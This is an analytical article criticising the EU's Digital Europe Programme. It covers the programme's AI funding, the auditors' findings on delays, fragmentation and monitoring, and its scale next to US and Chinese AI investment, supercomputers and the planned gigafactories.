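# Criticism of the EU's Digital Europe Programme and its record on trustworthy AI

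## What the programme funds and who has assessed it

The Digital Europe Programme is an €8.16 billion European Union fund for deploying digital technology between 2021 and 2027. It pays for supercomputers, sites where companies can try out AI products, data-sharing systems, cybersecurity tools, training courses and advice for small firms. The European Commission, the EU's executive, runs the programme. Since 2018 the EU has said that it wants AI to be both competitive and trustworthy, and Digital Europe is one of its two main funds for this goal.

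Horizon Europe is the EU's research programme. It funds basic AI research and its applications, while Digital Europe funds infrastructure such as testing sites and data spaces, according to the European Court of Auditors' *L'UE face au défi de l'intelligence artificielle* (2024), an audit of the EU's AI policy by its external auditor. Before 2021, according to the European Commission's *The Digital Europe Programme* (2025), the EU had no programme aimed at deployment, when organisations begin to use a technology outside the laboratory. In quantum computing, for instance, Horizon Europe pays for the research and Digital Europe buys the machines.

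In its formal reply to the auditors, the European Commission (2024) listed research on making AI more accurate, robust, safe and transparent under Horizon Europe. It would therefore be unfair to fault Digital Europe for not inventing new safety methods, and fairer to judge its record on trustworthy AI by what it does with existing technology.

### The budget and who manages it

The EU created the programme in April 2021 through *Regulation (EU) 2021/694 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). The European Parliament's *Proposal for a regulation establishing the Digital Europe Programme 2021-2027* summarises the Commission's original plan, which had a budget of €9.2 billion. The programme began with €7.6 billion. In September 2023, after a shortage of computer chips, the EU added semiconductors as a spending area and the total rose to €8.16 billion.

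The programme's total budget grew, but its AI funding fell. The Bulgarian government's page for *Regulation (EU) 2021/694 of the European Parliament and of the Council* gives about €2 billion for AI, while the amended law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/694 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), gives €1.66 billion. Semiconductors received €1.58 billion, of which only €800 million came from other EU programmes, according to the European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Digital Europe Programme* (2025). The EU also moved some Digital Europe money to a secure communications programme and to its cybersecurity agency. The five original areas ended up with about €1 billion less between them.

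The programme now has six spending areas, legally called "specific objectives". The table compares each one's indicative seven-year budget with its committed funds at the end of 2024. Committed funds are money legally assigned to projects, whether or not the projects had received it.

| Specific objective | Budget 2021–2027 (€ million) | Committed by end of 2024 (€ million) | Main manager |
|---|---|---|---|
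| 1. Supercomputing | 2,020 | 598 | EuroHPC Joint Undertaking |
| 2. Cloud, data and AI | 1,664 | 598 | Commission |
| 3. Cybersecurity | 1,400 | 526 | European Cybersecurity Competence Centre |
| 4. Advanced digital skills | 507 | 215 | Commission |
| 5. Deployment and best use of digital technology | 1,002 | 737 | Commission |
| 6. Semiconductors | 1,575 | 264 | Chips Joint Undertaking |
| Cross-cutting projects | – | 78 | – |
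| Total | 8,168 | 3,016 | |

Commitments had reached €3.02 billion, or 37% of the budget. AI had used 36% of its allocation, slightly less than the programme as a whole. These totals do not support the description of AI spending as "substantially ahead of plan" in *Interim Evaluation of the Digital Europe Programme* (Simmonds, Zeqo and colleagues, 2026), the study that consultants wrote for the Commission. The fifth objective was the one that ran ahead, taking 24% of the commitments with 12% of the budget, largely because it pays for a network of advice centres.

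The €598 million for the second objective does not measure the programme's AI spending, because part of it goes to cloud services and data-sharing software, and other objectives also fund AI. The first objective covers the AI factories, which are supercomputing centres with services for AI developers, and the fifth covers the advice centres, which help firms adopt AI and other technologies.

The Commission adopts work programmes that set out what it will fund over one or more years. Calls for proposals follow, and groups of companies, universities and public bodies apply. The Commission manages the AI grants itself, with help from two executive agencies. For supercomputing and semiconductors, it works through joint undertakings, which pool EU money with money from national governments and other partners.

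A grant normally covers half of a project's cost, so a consortium with a €10 million project receives €5 million and has to find the rest, known as co-funding. Grants to support small firms cover 75%, and grants for coordination work cover the full cost. Across the 537 grants signed by the end of 2024, the EU paid €1.75 billion of a total €3.17 billion, or 55%. In the part of Horizon Europe that deals with digital technology and industry, the European Commission puts the EU's share at 91%. Companies provided 27% of the co-funding in Digital Europe, some of them with help from national or regional grants. The 50% rule lets the EU support more work with the same money, but it excludes anyone who cannot raise the other half.

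### What the AI money offers a user

A testing and experimentation facility, or TEF, is a site or group of sites where developers try an AI product in realistic conditions before they sell it. By the end of 2024 the programme had set up four, covering health, manufacturing, farming, and cities and transport. The farming facility lists more than 200 services for companies that develop, test and launch AI and robotic products.

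The European Commission describes how one customer used the health facility. Median Technologies, a French company with around 250 employees, applies AI to medical images to improve the diagnosis and treatment of cancer. It wanted to test the quality of its AI and strengthen its processes as EU rules on AI tightened. LNE, the French national testing laboratory and a partner in the facility, reviewed the documents that describe how the company develops and evaluates its systems, including design papers, a table of risks and an evaluation plan. It identified where information was missing, which helped the company move towards certification.

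TEF-Health published this case as a success story, and it was the facility's first service to a small or medium-sized firm. LNE reviewed paperwork. The Commission's account mentions no trial of the software on patients' images, no measured error rate and no final test report. Finding a gap in a cancer product's risk analysis before a regulator or hospital does is valuable, but a document review falls short of testing and refining AI models in "large-scale, real-world environments", which is how the Commission describes the work of TEFs.

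The AI-on-demand platform is an online catalogue where developers can look for datasets, tools and specialists. In 2024 the European Commission counted more than 193,000 items on it. The idea goes back to the "libraries of algorithms" in the 2021 law, which could hold anything from simple classification methods to speech recognition and drone navigation. The European Union wanted these libraries open to everyone on fair and non-discriminatory terms.

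The programme also funds data spaces, which give organisations common rules and software for sharing data. Hospitals, carmakers and museums hold data that could train useful AI, but they often lack a safe and lawful way to share it. By the end of 2024, the Commission had data spaces running in seven fields, including health, language, mobility and manufacturing. One health project offers a public catalogue of 46 sets of cancer images, with some 200,000 images from around 20,000 patients. It also gives institutions that hold such data legal and technical help with granting access to it.

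Firms that do not develop AI are more likely to encounter the programme through a European Digital Innovation Hub (EDIH), a regional centre where companies and public bodies can get training, try a technology before investing in it, and find help with raising money. More than 150 hubs were open by the end of 2024, covering 90% of European regions. Training made up 30% of the services they delivered and technology testing 25%, according to the European Commission. Customers may want help with cybersecurity or ordinary software, so only part of the hubs' budget goes to AI.

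### What "trustworthy" means, and what the law promises

The EU's definition of trustworthy AI comes from guidelines that the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a panel appointed by the Commission, published in April 2019. Trustworthy AI, on this definition, is lawful, ethical and robust: it obeys the law, respects ethical principles and values, and does not cause harm by accident. The group turned this into seven requirements:

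- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

The 2019 guidelines were voluntary. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, made part of them binding, chiefly for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or works inside certain medical devices. Providers of these systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, give clear instructions, and design the system so that people can oversee it. They must also make it appropriately accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks. Other parts of the guidelines, especially environmental well-being, stayed largely voluntary, and most everyday AI falls outside the high-risk class.

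Digital Europe's own legal commitments on AI predate the AI Act. Article 5 of the programme's regulation says the EU will build AI capacity "while guaranteeing a human-centric and inclusive approach that respects Union values". AI products and data that the programme makes available must respect privacy and security by design and comply fully with data protection law. The Commission must take account of the expert group's recommendations when it writes ethical requirements into the work programmes, and must include those requirements in calls and grant agreements. It must check compliance "where appropriate" and may suspend, reduce or end funding for projects that do not comply.

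The European Union made these conditions on recipients' behaviour enforceable, but they are not goals. The same article sets four operational objectives for the AI money: build capacity, open it to users, strengthen and connect testing facilities, and speed the move from innovation to commercial use. None of the four is to make AI safer or easier to oversee, although a good testing facility might do both. The ethics clause applies to every project under the programme's second objective, whoever manages it, but the articles on supercomputing and on the hubs contain no matching clause.

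### The audit and the evaluation

Most of the evidence on the programme comes from two large assessments. One is the Court of Auditors' Special Report 08/2024, published in May 2024. The auditors examined whether the Commission had been effective in developing a European AI "ecosystem", meaning the researchers, companies and public bodies that create and use AI. They looked at how the Commission coordinated the EU's AI plans and related legislation from 2018 to 2023, at EU-funded measures to help AI innovations reach the market, and at research funding from 2014 to 2022. They covered Digital Europe mainly under the market measures, as the source of funding for infrastructure that small firms could use.

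The European Court of Auditors studied Commission files and interviewed officials. It surveyed the 27 national authorities that coordinate AI policy, of which 20 replied, and spoke with authorities in Belgium, Finland and Spain. It also selected ten completed research projects and visited the funding recipients for four of them. All ten came from Horizon 2020, the predecessor of Horizon Europe, so none was funded by Digital Europe. The auditors did not examine digital skills or the text of the AI Act.

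Timing also limits the audit. The European Commission replied that its AI infrastructure had been fully operational only since March 2024, two months before the audit was published. In the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 08/2024* (2024), national governments noted that the audit came too early to cover the AI factories and the final AI Act, and invited the auditors to return to the subject.

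The interim evaluation looks at Digital Europe alone and covers November 2021 to December 2024. The programme's regulation required one within four years of the start, and the European Commission published it on 18 December 2025. Two consultancies, Technopolis Group and Ramboll, did the supporting study, which drew on over 100 interviews, five surveys with 1,756 participants, a public consultation with 789 responses, six focus groups, three case studies and a cost-benefit analysis. The Commission used this work to answer 38 questions about the programme's effectiveness, efficiency, relevance, coherence and the value of acting at EU level.

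This is far more evidence about the programme than the auditors had, but the Commission runs the programme, ordered the evaluation and set its questions. Trustworthiness is not one of the five headings. According to the evaluation, it is too early to judge economic effects.

Readers of this evidence have come to three different views. The European Court of Auditors found that EU investment in AI had not kept pace with global leaders and that testing facilities, data spaces and the AI-on-demand platform had been slow to start. National governments, in the Council of the European Union, agreed that investment must grow. Critics concerned with the public interest argue that the money serves the adoption of AI more than its safety or its value to society. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, has made a similar argument about Europe's AI industrial policy in general, and the four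 objectives in Article 5 give the complaint some support. The European Commission, with broad support from its consultants, holds that the programme is on track for its size. It calls the budget "relatively modest" for the programme's goals, but says that most of the planned facilities and services have arrived on schedule and that the people who use them are beginning to benefit.

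## Was the money too slow and too scattered?

The Court of Auditors and the Commission both accept that Digital Europe started late. They disagree about how much the delay mattered and whether the programme's many separate projects work together.

### How late the AI facilities were

In its full audit, *ES užmojis dirbtinio intelekto srityje* (2024), the European Court of Auditors found delays in the Commission's delivery of three kinds of AI infrastructure: the advice hubs, the testing facilities and the AI-on-demand platform.

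The programme's regulation required a network of hubs by April 2022. Most of the first 136 hubs began work in January 2023, and another 15 were still not running at the end of June 2023. The four testing facilities followed in 2023 but could not serve customers straight away, because building the test platforms takes more than a year. The manufacturing facility planned to run at full capacity for only three years of its five-year project. A 2018 EU plan had foreseen €1.5 billion of EU money for such facilities, but the Commission had committed €110.8 million by the time of the audit.

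The AI-on-demand platform was further behind, and the Commission had not yet chosen a consortium to build it. This was partly because the whole programme started late and the Commission had to repeat the call for proposals. The Commission also needed extra time to find out what users wanted, because it had not studied their needs while preparing the programme. That last delay is hard to blame on the legislators. The Commission had also promised to start a programme in 2021 to help public bodies adopt AI, but had got only as far as a study.

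By mid-2023 the Commission had issued calls for about 30% of the AI budget. Three-quarters of that money, €437 million, was for data spaces. The European Court of Auditors attributed the slow pace partly to the late adoption of the regulation and the first work programmes. It warned that delayed facilities would be less useful because the AI market changes so fast.

In its reply to the auditors, the European Commission described the AI infrastructure as "fully operational as of March 2024", but it also said that the testing facilities, hubs, platform and data spaces were in "different phases of implementation", with benefits to come over the following months and years. The second description fits the later evidence better. According to the Commission, the testing facilities, hubs and platform were all serving users by the end of 2024, but data spaces for energy, tourism, skills, agriculture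 and the environment were still in development. The auditors were right about the delays, though the Commission had ended most of them within about a year of the audit.

Robert Praas, an AI specialist at the Brussels think tank CEPS, called the audit an "accurate assessment" in Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024). He said the EU was doing "too little too late on AI innovation" and guessed that the Commission had too few staff who could carry out its plans. His criticism and the article's headline finding both concern EU AI policy as a whole. The auditors found a €600 million shortfall in AI spending in 2021 and 2022, which they attributed mainly to the late start of Horizon Europe.

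### Coordination with governments and between projects

National governments help pay for Digital Europe's hubs, testing facilities and supercomputers, but the auditors found that the Commission's coordination with them had "limited effects". An expert group of national officials was responsible for coordinating the EU's AI plans, but it had no detailed mandate and the Council did not follow up its work. The EU had asked every country to adopt an AI strategy by June 2019. Only ten had published one by then, and Bulgaria, Croatia, Greece and Romania still had none in mid-2023. Nine of the 20 national authorities that answered the auditors' survey had set multi-year targets for public AI spending.

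The European Commission replied that its first plan had worked, since 23 countries adopted strategies, some of them late. It also pointed to an expert group set up in 2022 and to the AI Office, which it created in February 2024 to enforce the AI Act and support AI innovation. This reply addresses the complaint about missing strategies better than the complaint about money, because a country can have a strategy without committing any funds to a shared testing site.

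The auditors also criticised the lack of coordination in AI research, where they found "no EU body or committee to coordinate the projects", as Science|Business reported. Their example was three EU-funded projects to classify types of AI, which had no contact with each other. None of the three came from Digital Europe, so they are weak evidence of waste in this programme.

Under the Digital Europe regulation, hubs, testing facilities, the platform and supercomputers are supposed to support one another. The European Court of Auditors found that different consortia had built them at different times, with no coordinating body and no clear instructions from the Commission on how to cooperate. Calls for proposals required the hubs and the platform to coordinate but gave no procedure. The hubs' shared online catalogue did not explain what kinds of AI services they offered. The testing facilities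 had no shared catalogue, so a small firm in a country without a test site might never learn that it could use one elsewhere.

For comparison, the auditors described an American plan for a National AI Research Resource, with one agency in charge, a governing board and a single website for finding computing power, data and testing tools. The design is simpler for users. But it was still a plan, while the European facilities were already under construction, so the comparison is weak evidence of which approach works better in practice.

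### Monitoring

The auditors found that the Commission could not show what its AI spending had achieved. It had promised yearly reviews of its AI plans but produced one internal report, in 2022, which covered only some of its own actions and none of the recommendations to governments. Its research centre published three comparisons of national AI strategies before the Commission stopped the exercise.

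The European Court of Auditors and the European Commission disagree about how much the EU spent on AI in 2021 and 2022. The auditors counted €1.4 billion under the research programmes and Digital Europe, while the Commission counted more than €3 billion under Horizon Europe and Digital Europe. The auditors searched the titles of signed grants for terms such as "machine learning", which would miss projects that use AI without naming it in the title. The Commission counted money offered in calls and labelled the use of AI throughout Horizon Europe, which could bring in projects where AI plays a small part. Without an agreed method, nobody can tell which total is more accurate.

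The auditors recommended a common system for labelling AI spending across the EU budget, as well as AI-specific performance targets, but the European Commission rejected both. It argued that the labelling had no basis in the programmes' laws and would burden grant recipients, and that existing indicators were enough. Three of Digital Europe's 14 legal indicators concern AI. They measure how much partners invest in the testing facilities, how many users the facilities have, and how many organisations adopt AI as a result.

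Only the third would show whether testing led to anything, and at the end of 2024 the European Commission had no data on it. The evaluation's results table nevertheless marks it as on track. The evaluation also acknowledges a wider gap in the data, because grant recipients have no formal duty to track the people and firms that use their services, and data protection rules limit what the Commission can collect. The evaluators surveyed users in four areas instead. The Commission has improved its monitoring since the audit period, publishing a framework in early 2024 and adding ten indicators, but it could not yet answer the auditors' main question with the measures it cited in its reply.

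### What the Commission accepted

The audit's five recommendations had eight parts in total. The Commission accepted four parts and rejected four, which Science|Business called an unusually high number of refusals. National governments gave their view through the Council of the European Union in November 2024.

| Auditors' recommendation | Commission's reply | Council's position |
|---|---|---|
| Reassess the EU's AI investment targets | Accepted | Agreed |
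| Agree national investment targets | Rejected: could duplicate effort and increase fragmentation | Sided with the Commission |
| Monitor the EU's AI plan regularly | Accepted | Welcomed the Commission's new monitoring work |
| Assess the need for a special capital scheme for small AI firms | Rejected: less flexible and might overlap with other schemes | Sided with the Commission |
| Run AI facilities in a coordinated way with a single access point | Accepted | Agreed, with the hubs as access points |
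| Label AI spending across the EU budget | Rejected: no legal basis and more paperwork | Preferred more effort on using project results |
| Set AI-specific performance targets | Rejected: existing indicators suffice | Agreed that measurable targets are needed and asked for a review |
| Do more to bring research results to market | Accepted | Agreed |

The Council mostly backed the Commission where the auditors wanted more control over national spending. It was closer to the auditors on performance targets and called for "strengthened synergy and consolidation" among funding programmes. Governments have an interest in both positions, since national targets would bind them and a simpler system would help their firms.

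The most important accepted recommendation for Digital Europe was a single access point, due by mid-2026. The Commission chose the hubs for this role, so a small firm would go to its regional hub, which would direct it to a testing facility, a supercomputer or the online platform. The Commission noted that more than 90% of hubs declared AI expertise, but a declaration is weak evidence that staff can tell a medical software company which test it needs.

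The Commission has taken some steps to carry this out. It funds a consortium that helps the hubs share information, and in 2023 it opened a call for a similar project to coordinate the testing facilities. Ideal-ist, a network that advises applicants for EU digital funding, describes the call on its page *Testing and Experimentation Facility for Edge AI*. In October 2025 the Commission's Apply AI strategy set out to turn the hubs into "Experience Centres for AI" that guide firms to the other facilities. These measures address the right problem, but judging them would require the Commission to publish how many firms the hubs refer to other facilities and what happens to those firms afterwards.

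### How fast the programme moves now

The EU's seven-year budget began in January 2021. Parliament and the Council adopted the programme's regulation in late April, and the Commission adopted the first main work programmes in November, so the first main calls could not open for ten months. The Commission shares responsibility for this delay with Parliament and the Council, because it could not spend the money until they had adopted the regulation.

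The Commission has nine months after a call closes to sign grants with the winners, a period known as time-to-grant. Reportedly, 48% of Digital Europe calls missed this limit in 2022 and 26% missed it in 2024. Horizon Europe reportedly averages 273 days, or about nine months. The comparison suggests that Digital Europe is no longer unusually slow at signing grants, although an average and a share of late calls measure different things.

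Faster grants help applicants, who may have to hold staff and partners in place while they wait, but grant speed does not measure how soon a facility opens. The time to grant is counted from the call's deadline, so it leaves out the time the Commission takes to plan the work and the weeks or months when the call is open. It ends at signature, before anyone has bought equipment or hired staff. If a call fails and the Commission repeats it, as happened with the AI-on-demand platform, the second call can meet the nine-month limit even though users have waited much longer.

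Almost three years passed between the adoption of the regulation in April 2021 and March 2024, when the Commission described the testing facilities as operational. Even if a grant took the full nine months allowed to sign, that would account for only about a quarter of the time. A better measure than the time to sign a grant would be the time from the work programme to the first paying or supported customer.

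The starting point also explains how the Commission can call the programme "on track or ahead of schedule" after an audit that found many delays. The evaluation compares most results with milestones for particular years, some as late as 2030, while the auditors compared the facilities with the dates in the law and in earlier EU plans. A hub network that missed its legal deadline in 2022 can still be on course to meet a user target in 2027.

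The spending record is mixed. The 37% committed by the end of 2024, four years into a seven-year budget, somewhat understates progress because it excludes money the Commission had set aside without yet choosing recipients. The AI factories moved faster than the earlier facilities. According to the Commission, which announced them in January 2024 after the rise of generative AI, the EU had selected seven by the end of that year and 12 more by October 2025, though selection is only the first step.

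### Too many managers and rules

Digital Europe ran on ten separate work programmes between 2021 and 2024. The Commission and its two executive agencies manage parts of the money alongside other bodies, including two joint undertakings, a cybersecurity centre, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the European Investment Fund, the European Space Agency and two weather organisations.

Some of this division makes sense. A weather centre is well placed to run a digital model of the Earth's climate, and few AI firms will need to deal with it. The division is a bigger problem for a start-up that wants several kinds of help, because it has to apply for each one separately. The start-up might get advice from a regional hub, test its product at a facility funded through the Commission, train a model on a supercomputer run through EuroHPC, and seek investment from a fund backed by the European Investment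 Fund.

Data spaces had a similar problem with software. The European Commission developed Simpl, a common software layer with a €156 million budget, so that data spaces could work together. According to the Commission, the first version reached them in late 2024, when data spaces in seven fields were already in place. Common software is more useful if it arrives before separate projects have made their own technical choices.

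The hubs face two sets of rules because they receive money from both the EU and national or regional authorities. EU state aid law limits the support those authorities can give to companies, but it does not apply in the same way to grants that come directly from the Commission. Some hubs combined Digital Europe grants with money from the Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU's post-pandemic investment fund, but the wider attempt to join up the two funds failed. EU rules do not allow both funds to pay for the same cost. Their timetables also differ, as countries had to complete their recovery projects by August 2026, while some Digital Europe projects run until 2031.

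Applicants to sensitive parts of the programme, including some AI calls, must also show who owns and controls them, because the EU can exclude companies controlled by owners outside the Union for security reasons. The European Commission acknowledged that applying such restrictions for the first time contributed to the early delays. The checks are useful when public money pays for critical infrastructure, but they take time, particularly for start-ups with foreign investors.

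Only 2% of the services that hubs provide reportedly cross a national border. This is partly to be expected, because the EU designed the hubs to be regional and a small manufacturer usually wants help nearby and in its own language. The low share matters more for specialised AI. The programme requires at least one hub with AI expertise in each country, but one hub is unlikely to cover medical imaging, farm robots and language models equally well. A firm that needs a particular specialist should be able to find one in another country.

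### Who can afford to take part

For many applicants, the 50% funding rule may be a bigger obstacle than the number of managers. The 56 grants for AI, cloud and data signed by the end of 2024 averaged €8.3 million of EU money each, according to the European Commission. At a 50% rate, a typical consortium has to raise about the same amount from other sources. A large company can cover its share from its own budget, but a university, a small firm or a regional authority may depend on a national grant that arrives months later or not at all.

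The rule was supposed to bring in private money. When the auditors criticised weak private co-financing of AI research, the European Commission responded that Digital Europe's private co-financing rate was at least 50% in most cases. But according to the later evaluation, companies covered only 12% of the total cost of the programme's grants. Much of the half not covered by the EU came from public bodies, universities and other organisations, so the rule often moves the cost to another public budget.

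The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, trade unions and civil society groups in EU policymaking, has called for the EU to pay at least 80% of project costs. On a €10 million project, the partners would pay €2 million instead of €5 million. This would open the programme to more applicants, but the same budget would support fewer projects. At 80%, the €1.75 billion in grants signed by the end of 2024 would have supported about €2.2 billion of work, compared with the actual €3.17 billion.

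Raising the EU funding rate only for those who struggle most to find matching funds would cost less than raising it for everyone. Extending the 75% rate of the existing small-firm grants to small firms and public bodies in the large AI projects would address much of the Committee's concern without giving large companies a bigger subsidy.

### The proposed European Competitiveness Fund

The Commission's main remedy for fragmentation is to replace Digital Europe. In July 2025 it proposed a European Competitiveness Fund for 2028–2034, which would merge Digital Europe with more than a dozen other EU funding instruments. The fund would have a single set of rules and cover four areas: clean industry, health and biotechnology, digital technology, and defence and space. The Commission proposed €51.5 billion for the digital area, which would also include work that other programmes now fund, such as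 communications networks.

A single rulebook could help applicants by making it easier to combine a grant with an equity investment, or to support a company from research to its first customers. The merger would not by itself make a hub refer firms to the right testing facility, speed up the construction of a supercomputer or produce data on whether users adopt AI. It could also make AI spending harder to track, because one large digital budget would cover many activities and the Commission has already refused to label AI spending across the EU budget.

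In late 2026 the fund was still a proposal. Parliament and the Council have to agree on its rules, and its size depends on the next seven-year budget, which needs the unanimous support of national governments and the consent of Parliament. If the negotiations finish as late as they did for Digital Europe, the first main calls will again open most of a year after the budget period begins.

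## Was the programme too small to matter?

Even a fast, well-coordinated programme could be too small to make a difference. Critics who say Digital Europe was too small compare European AI investment with American and Chinese investment. The Commission itself argued in its 2018 impact assessment for the programme that the EU urgently needed stronger computing, AI, cybersecurity and digital skills to keep pace with the US and China.

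### The gap and the targets

The European Court of Auditors cited estimates that the gap between American and European AI investment more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, to over €10 billion. The EU's 2018 targets called for €20 billion of public and private investment in total over 2018–2020, then €20 billion a year for the next decade. The EU budget was to supply €1.5 billion in the first period and €1 billion a year from 2021 to 2027. The auditors called the targets vague and outdated, and noted that nobody had settled how much each national government would contribute.

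Under these targets, the EU budget was meant to supply only 5% of the yearly total. Digital Europe's budget for cloud, data and AI averages about €240 million a year, a quarter of the EU's share and just over 1% of the total. The programme was small because the 2018 plan left almost all investment to governments and companies.

The Commission nearly met its first spending target, Science|Business reported. The later €600 million shortfall was against a target of €2 billion for 2021–22. It is weak evidence against Digital Europe, because two years of the programme's average AI budget come to about €480 million, which could not have filled the gap left by Horizon Europe's late start.

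Europe is furthest behind in private investment. In 2023, AI companies raised €55 billion of venture capital in the US, €18 billion in China and €8 billion in the EU, according to OECD figures that Science|Business cited. The gap between the US and the EU that year was almost six times Digital Europe's seven-year budget for all its activities.

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made a broader economic case in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. According to the European Commission's summary, the EU's productivity lags behind America's mainly because the EU is weak in key digital technologies. Excluding the digital technology sector, the summary says, productivity growth over the past 20 years would be broadly comparable. The Commission adds that since 2017 American developers have built about 70% of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems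 behind products such as chatbots. These figures show the size of the problem, but not how much public money it would take to change it.

### How far the money went

The 2018 impact assessment put Europe's AI investment gap at €10 billion a year. The table compares this estimate with Digital Europe's committed funds, spread over the 38 months from the first main work programmes to the end of 2024.

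| What counts as AI spending | Committed (€ million) | Per year (€ million) | Share of the €10 billion gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud, data and AI | 598 | 190 | 1.9% |
| Cloud, data, AI and supercomputing | 1,196 | 380 | 3.8% |
| The whole programme | 3,016 | 950 | 9.5% |

The first row leaves out the AI factories, and the second includes climate modelling and other scientific computing, so the programme's AI spending probably lies between the two figures. Even if all of Digital Europe's money had gone to AI, it would have covered less than a tenth of the gap. The later years will change little, since the European Commission plans to invest €3.2 billion across all six spending areas in 2025–2027, or just over €1 billion a year.

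The €10 billion figure is a rough yardstick. The auditors' figures suggest that the gap more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, to a little over €10 billion. If so, it was probably nearer €5 billion when the Commission put it at €10 billion, though the two institutions may have measured different things. The bigger problem is that the comparison sets public spending against a gap that is mostly in private investment.

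Research by governments and universities equals 0.72% of GDP in the EU, 0.64% in the US and 0.57% in China, according to the European Commission's *Monitoring of EU-level recommendations 2025* (2026). Research by companies equals 1.49% of GDP in the EU and 2.70% in the US. These figures cover every field, not only AI, but they suggest that Europe's shortfall in research spending comes from its companies. A larger Digital Europe would help close that gap only if it led companies to invest more of their own money.

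Comparing the programme's commitments with the capital spending of American cloud companies is also misleading. Those companies buy land, buildings, chips and power for data centres, and expect to recover the money from customers. Digital Europe awarded 77% of its commitments for cloud, data and AI as grants, which pay for staff and services as well as equipment. Its supercomputing money is closer to capital spending, because most of it is spent on machines.

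National AI budgets are a fairer comparison because they are also public and yearly. France has budgeted about €1 billion a year since 2022 and Germany between €483 million and €625 million a year since 2018, according to OECD figures cited by the European Commission. Italy's budget is €270 million and Spain's is €100 million. Digital Europe's €190 million a year for cloud, data and AI would put it between Spain and Italy. The national figures are budgets rather than confirmed spending, and some include EU or private money. Only 12 EU countries have a separate AI budget. With those cautions, Digital Europe's budget is similar in size to the AI budget of one medium-sized member state, but it is spread over 27 countries.

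### Did it draw in other money?

The Commission calls the budget "relatively modest" but argues that the programme is one part of a much larger effort and attracts money from others. It estimates that €208 billion of EU spending went to the digital transition between 2021 and 2024, with the largest amounts in the post-pandemic recovery fund, regional policy and Horizon Europe. Digital Europe's commitments equal 1.4% of that total. The wider spending is a good answer to the criticism that the EU neglects digital technology in general, but a weaker one on AI, because the Commission does not track how much of the recovery fund pays for it.

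The second part of the argument is about leverage, the other money that EU funding is said to draw in. For the grants signed by the end of 2024, participants must find €1.41 billion, or 81 cents for each euro from the EU. The European Commission calls this a "significant leverage effect". But the 50% funding rule largely fixes this ratio in advance, so the ratio cannot show whether participants would have spent the money on similar work without the grant.

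The Commission's larger estimate puts total leverage at 225–305% of the grants, or €3.9 billion to €5.3 billion on grants of €1.75 billion. To reach it, the Commission added money that recipients attracted beyond the required co-funding, including their own spending on follow-up projects, and extrapolated from there. But a shorter Commission report published the same day put the effect at €2.3 billion to €7 billion. The top of that range is three times the bottom, which makes it a poor basis for deciding whether the programme was large enough.

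Companies covered only 12% of project costs. By the European Commission's count, large companies provided €185 million and smaller ones about €200 million, which together comes to 22 cents for each euro of EU grant. Public co-funding is still useful, because a government that pays half the cost of a shared testing site may save its neighbours from building their own. But co-funding by governments does little to address a shortage of private investment.

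Digital Europe's investments in venture capital funds may do better by this measure. By the end of 2024 the programme had committed €84 million to funds for digital technology and €67 million to support for semiconductor companies. The European Commission expects these investments to mobilise almost 15 times as much, or about €2.2 billion. The digital funds had backed 38 organisations, most working on AI. If the forecast holds, this small part of the programme will bring in more money than the co-funding of all 537 grants.

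### Supercomputers and AI factories

Supercomputing is the Commission's best evidence that a modest budget can pay for something large. In 2020 the EU had 5% of the world's high-performance computing facilities but used a third of the computing resources. When Digital Europe began, none of the world's ten fastest supercomputers had EU funding.

JUPITER, which the EU launched in September 2025, is the first supercomputer in the EU to pass a billion billion calculations per second. A second European machine of this class, Alice Recoque, is due in 2027. JUPITER ranked fifth in the world in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The ranking is a better guide to scientific computing than to AI, because it uses a test of high-precision arithmetic and covers only machines whose owners submit results.

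The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) puts total investment in EU supercomputers and AI factories at €10 billion for 2021–2027, about five times Digital Europe's own supercomputing budget. Pooling funds made this possible. National governments and other EU programmes supply much of the other money, so only part of the credit belongs to Digital Europe.

The same applies to the 19 AI factories. Digital Europe helps buy and upgrade their computers, while Horizon Europe pays to set up and run the centres. The factories and 13 "antennas", which give users elsewhere remote access, represent about €2.6 billion of investment. The European Commission expects the factories' 15 new supercomputers to increase Europe's AI computing power fivefold, but was still rolling out the network in June 2026. This is a real benefit to start-ups that could not otherwise afford to train a model.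 However, the best-equipped centres have up to 25,000 advanced AI processors, and the Commission itself says that leading the next wave of models will take far more.

### The gigafactories

The Commission has responded with plans for AI gigafactories, data centres with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each. In February 2025 it announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for up to five gigafactories. A first call for expressions of interest drew 77 proposals from 16 countries. The formal call was due at the end of 2025 but opened on 30 July 2026, by which time the plan had grown to seven sites. McNeil (2026) reported in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* that the EU hoped €10 billion of public money would attract €20 billion from private investors.

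Little of the public money is certain. The EU has committed €1 billion from its current budget, according to *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), a critique by the European think tank Open Future. Another €4 billion depends on the budget after 2027, and participating countries must at least match the EU's contribution. Private investors must first pay for construction, at an estimated €4–5 billion or more per site. The EU and national governments promise only to buy computing time once a site is running, and the EU's purchases cannot exceed 17% of the cost of the site's computing equipment.

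In its bid for a gigafactory site at Sines, Portugal offers to spend up to €200 million of public money on computing time, and EuroHPC would match that amount, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). Together these purchases would cover at most a tenth of the minimum cost of a gigafactory. The guaranteed purchases reduce the risk for investors, but they would still need many other customers.

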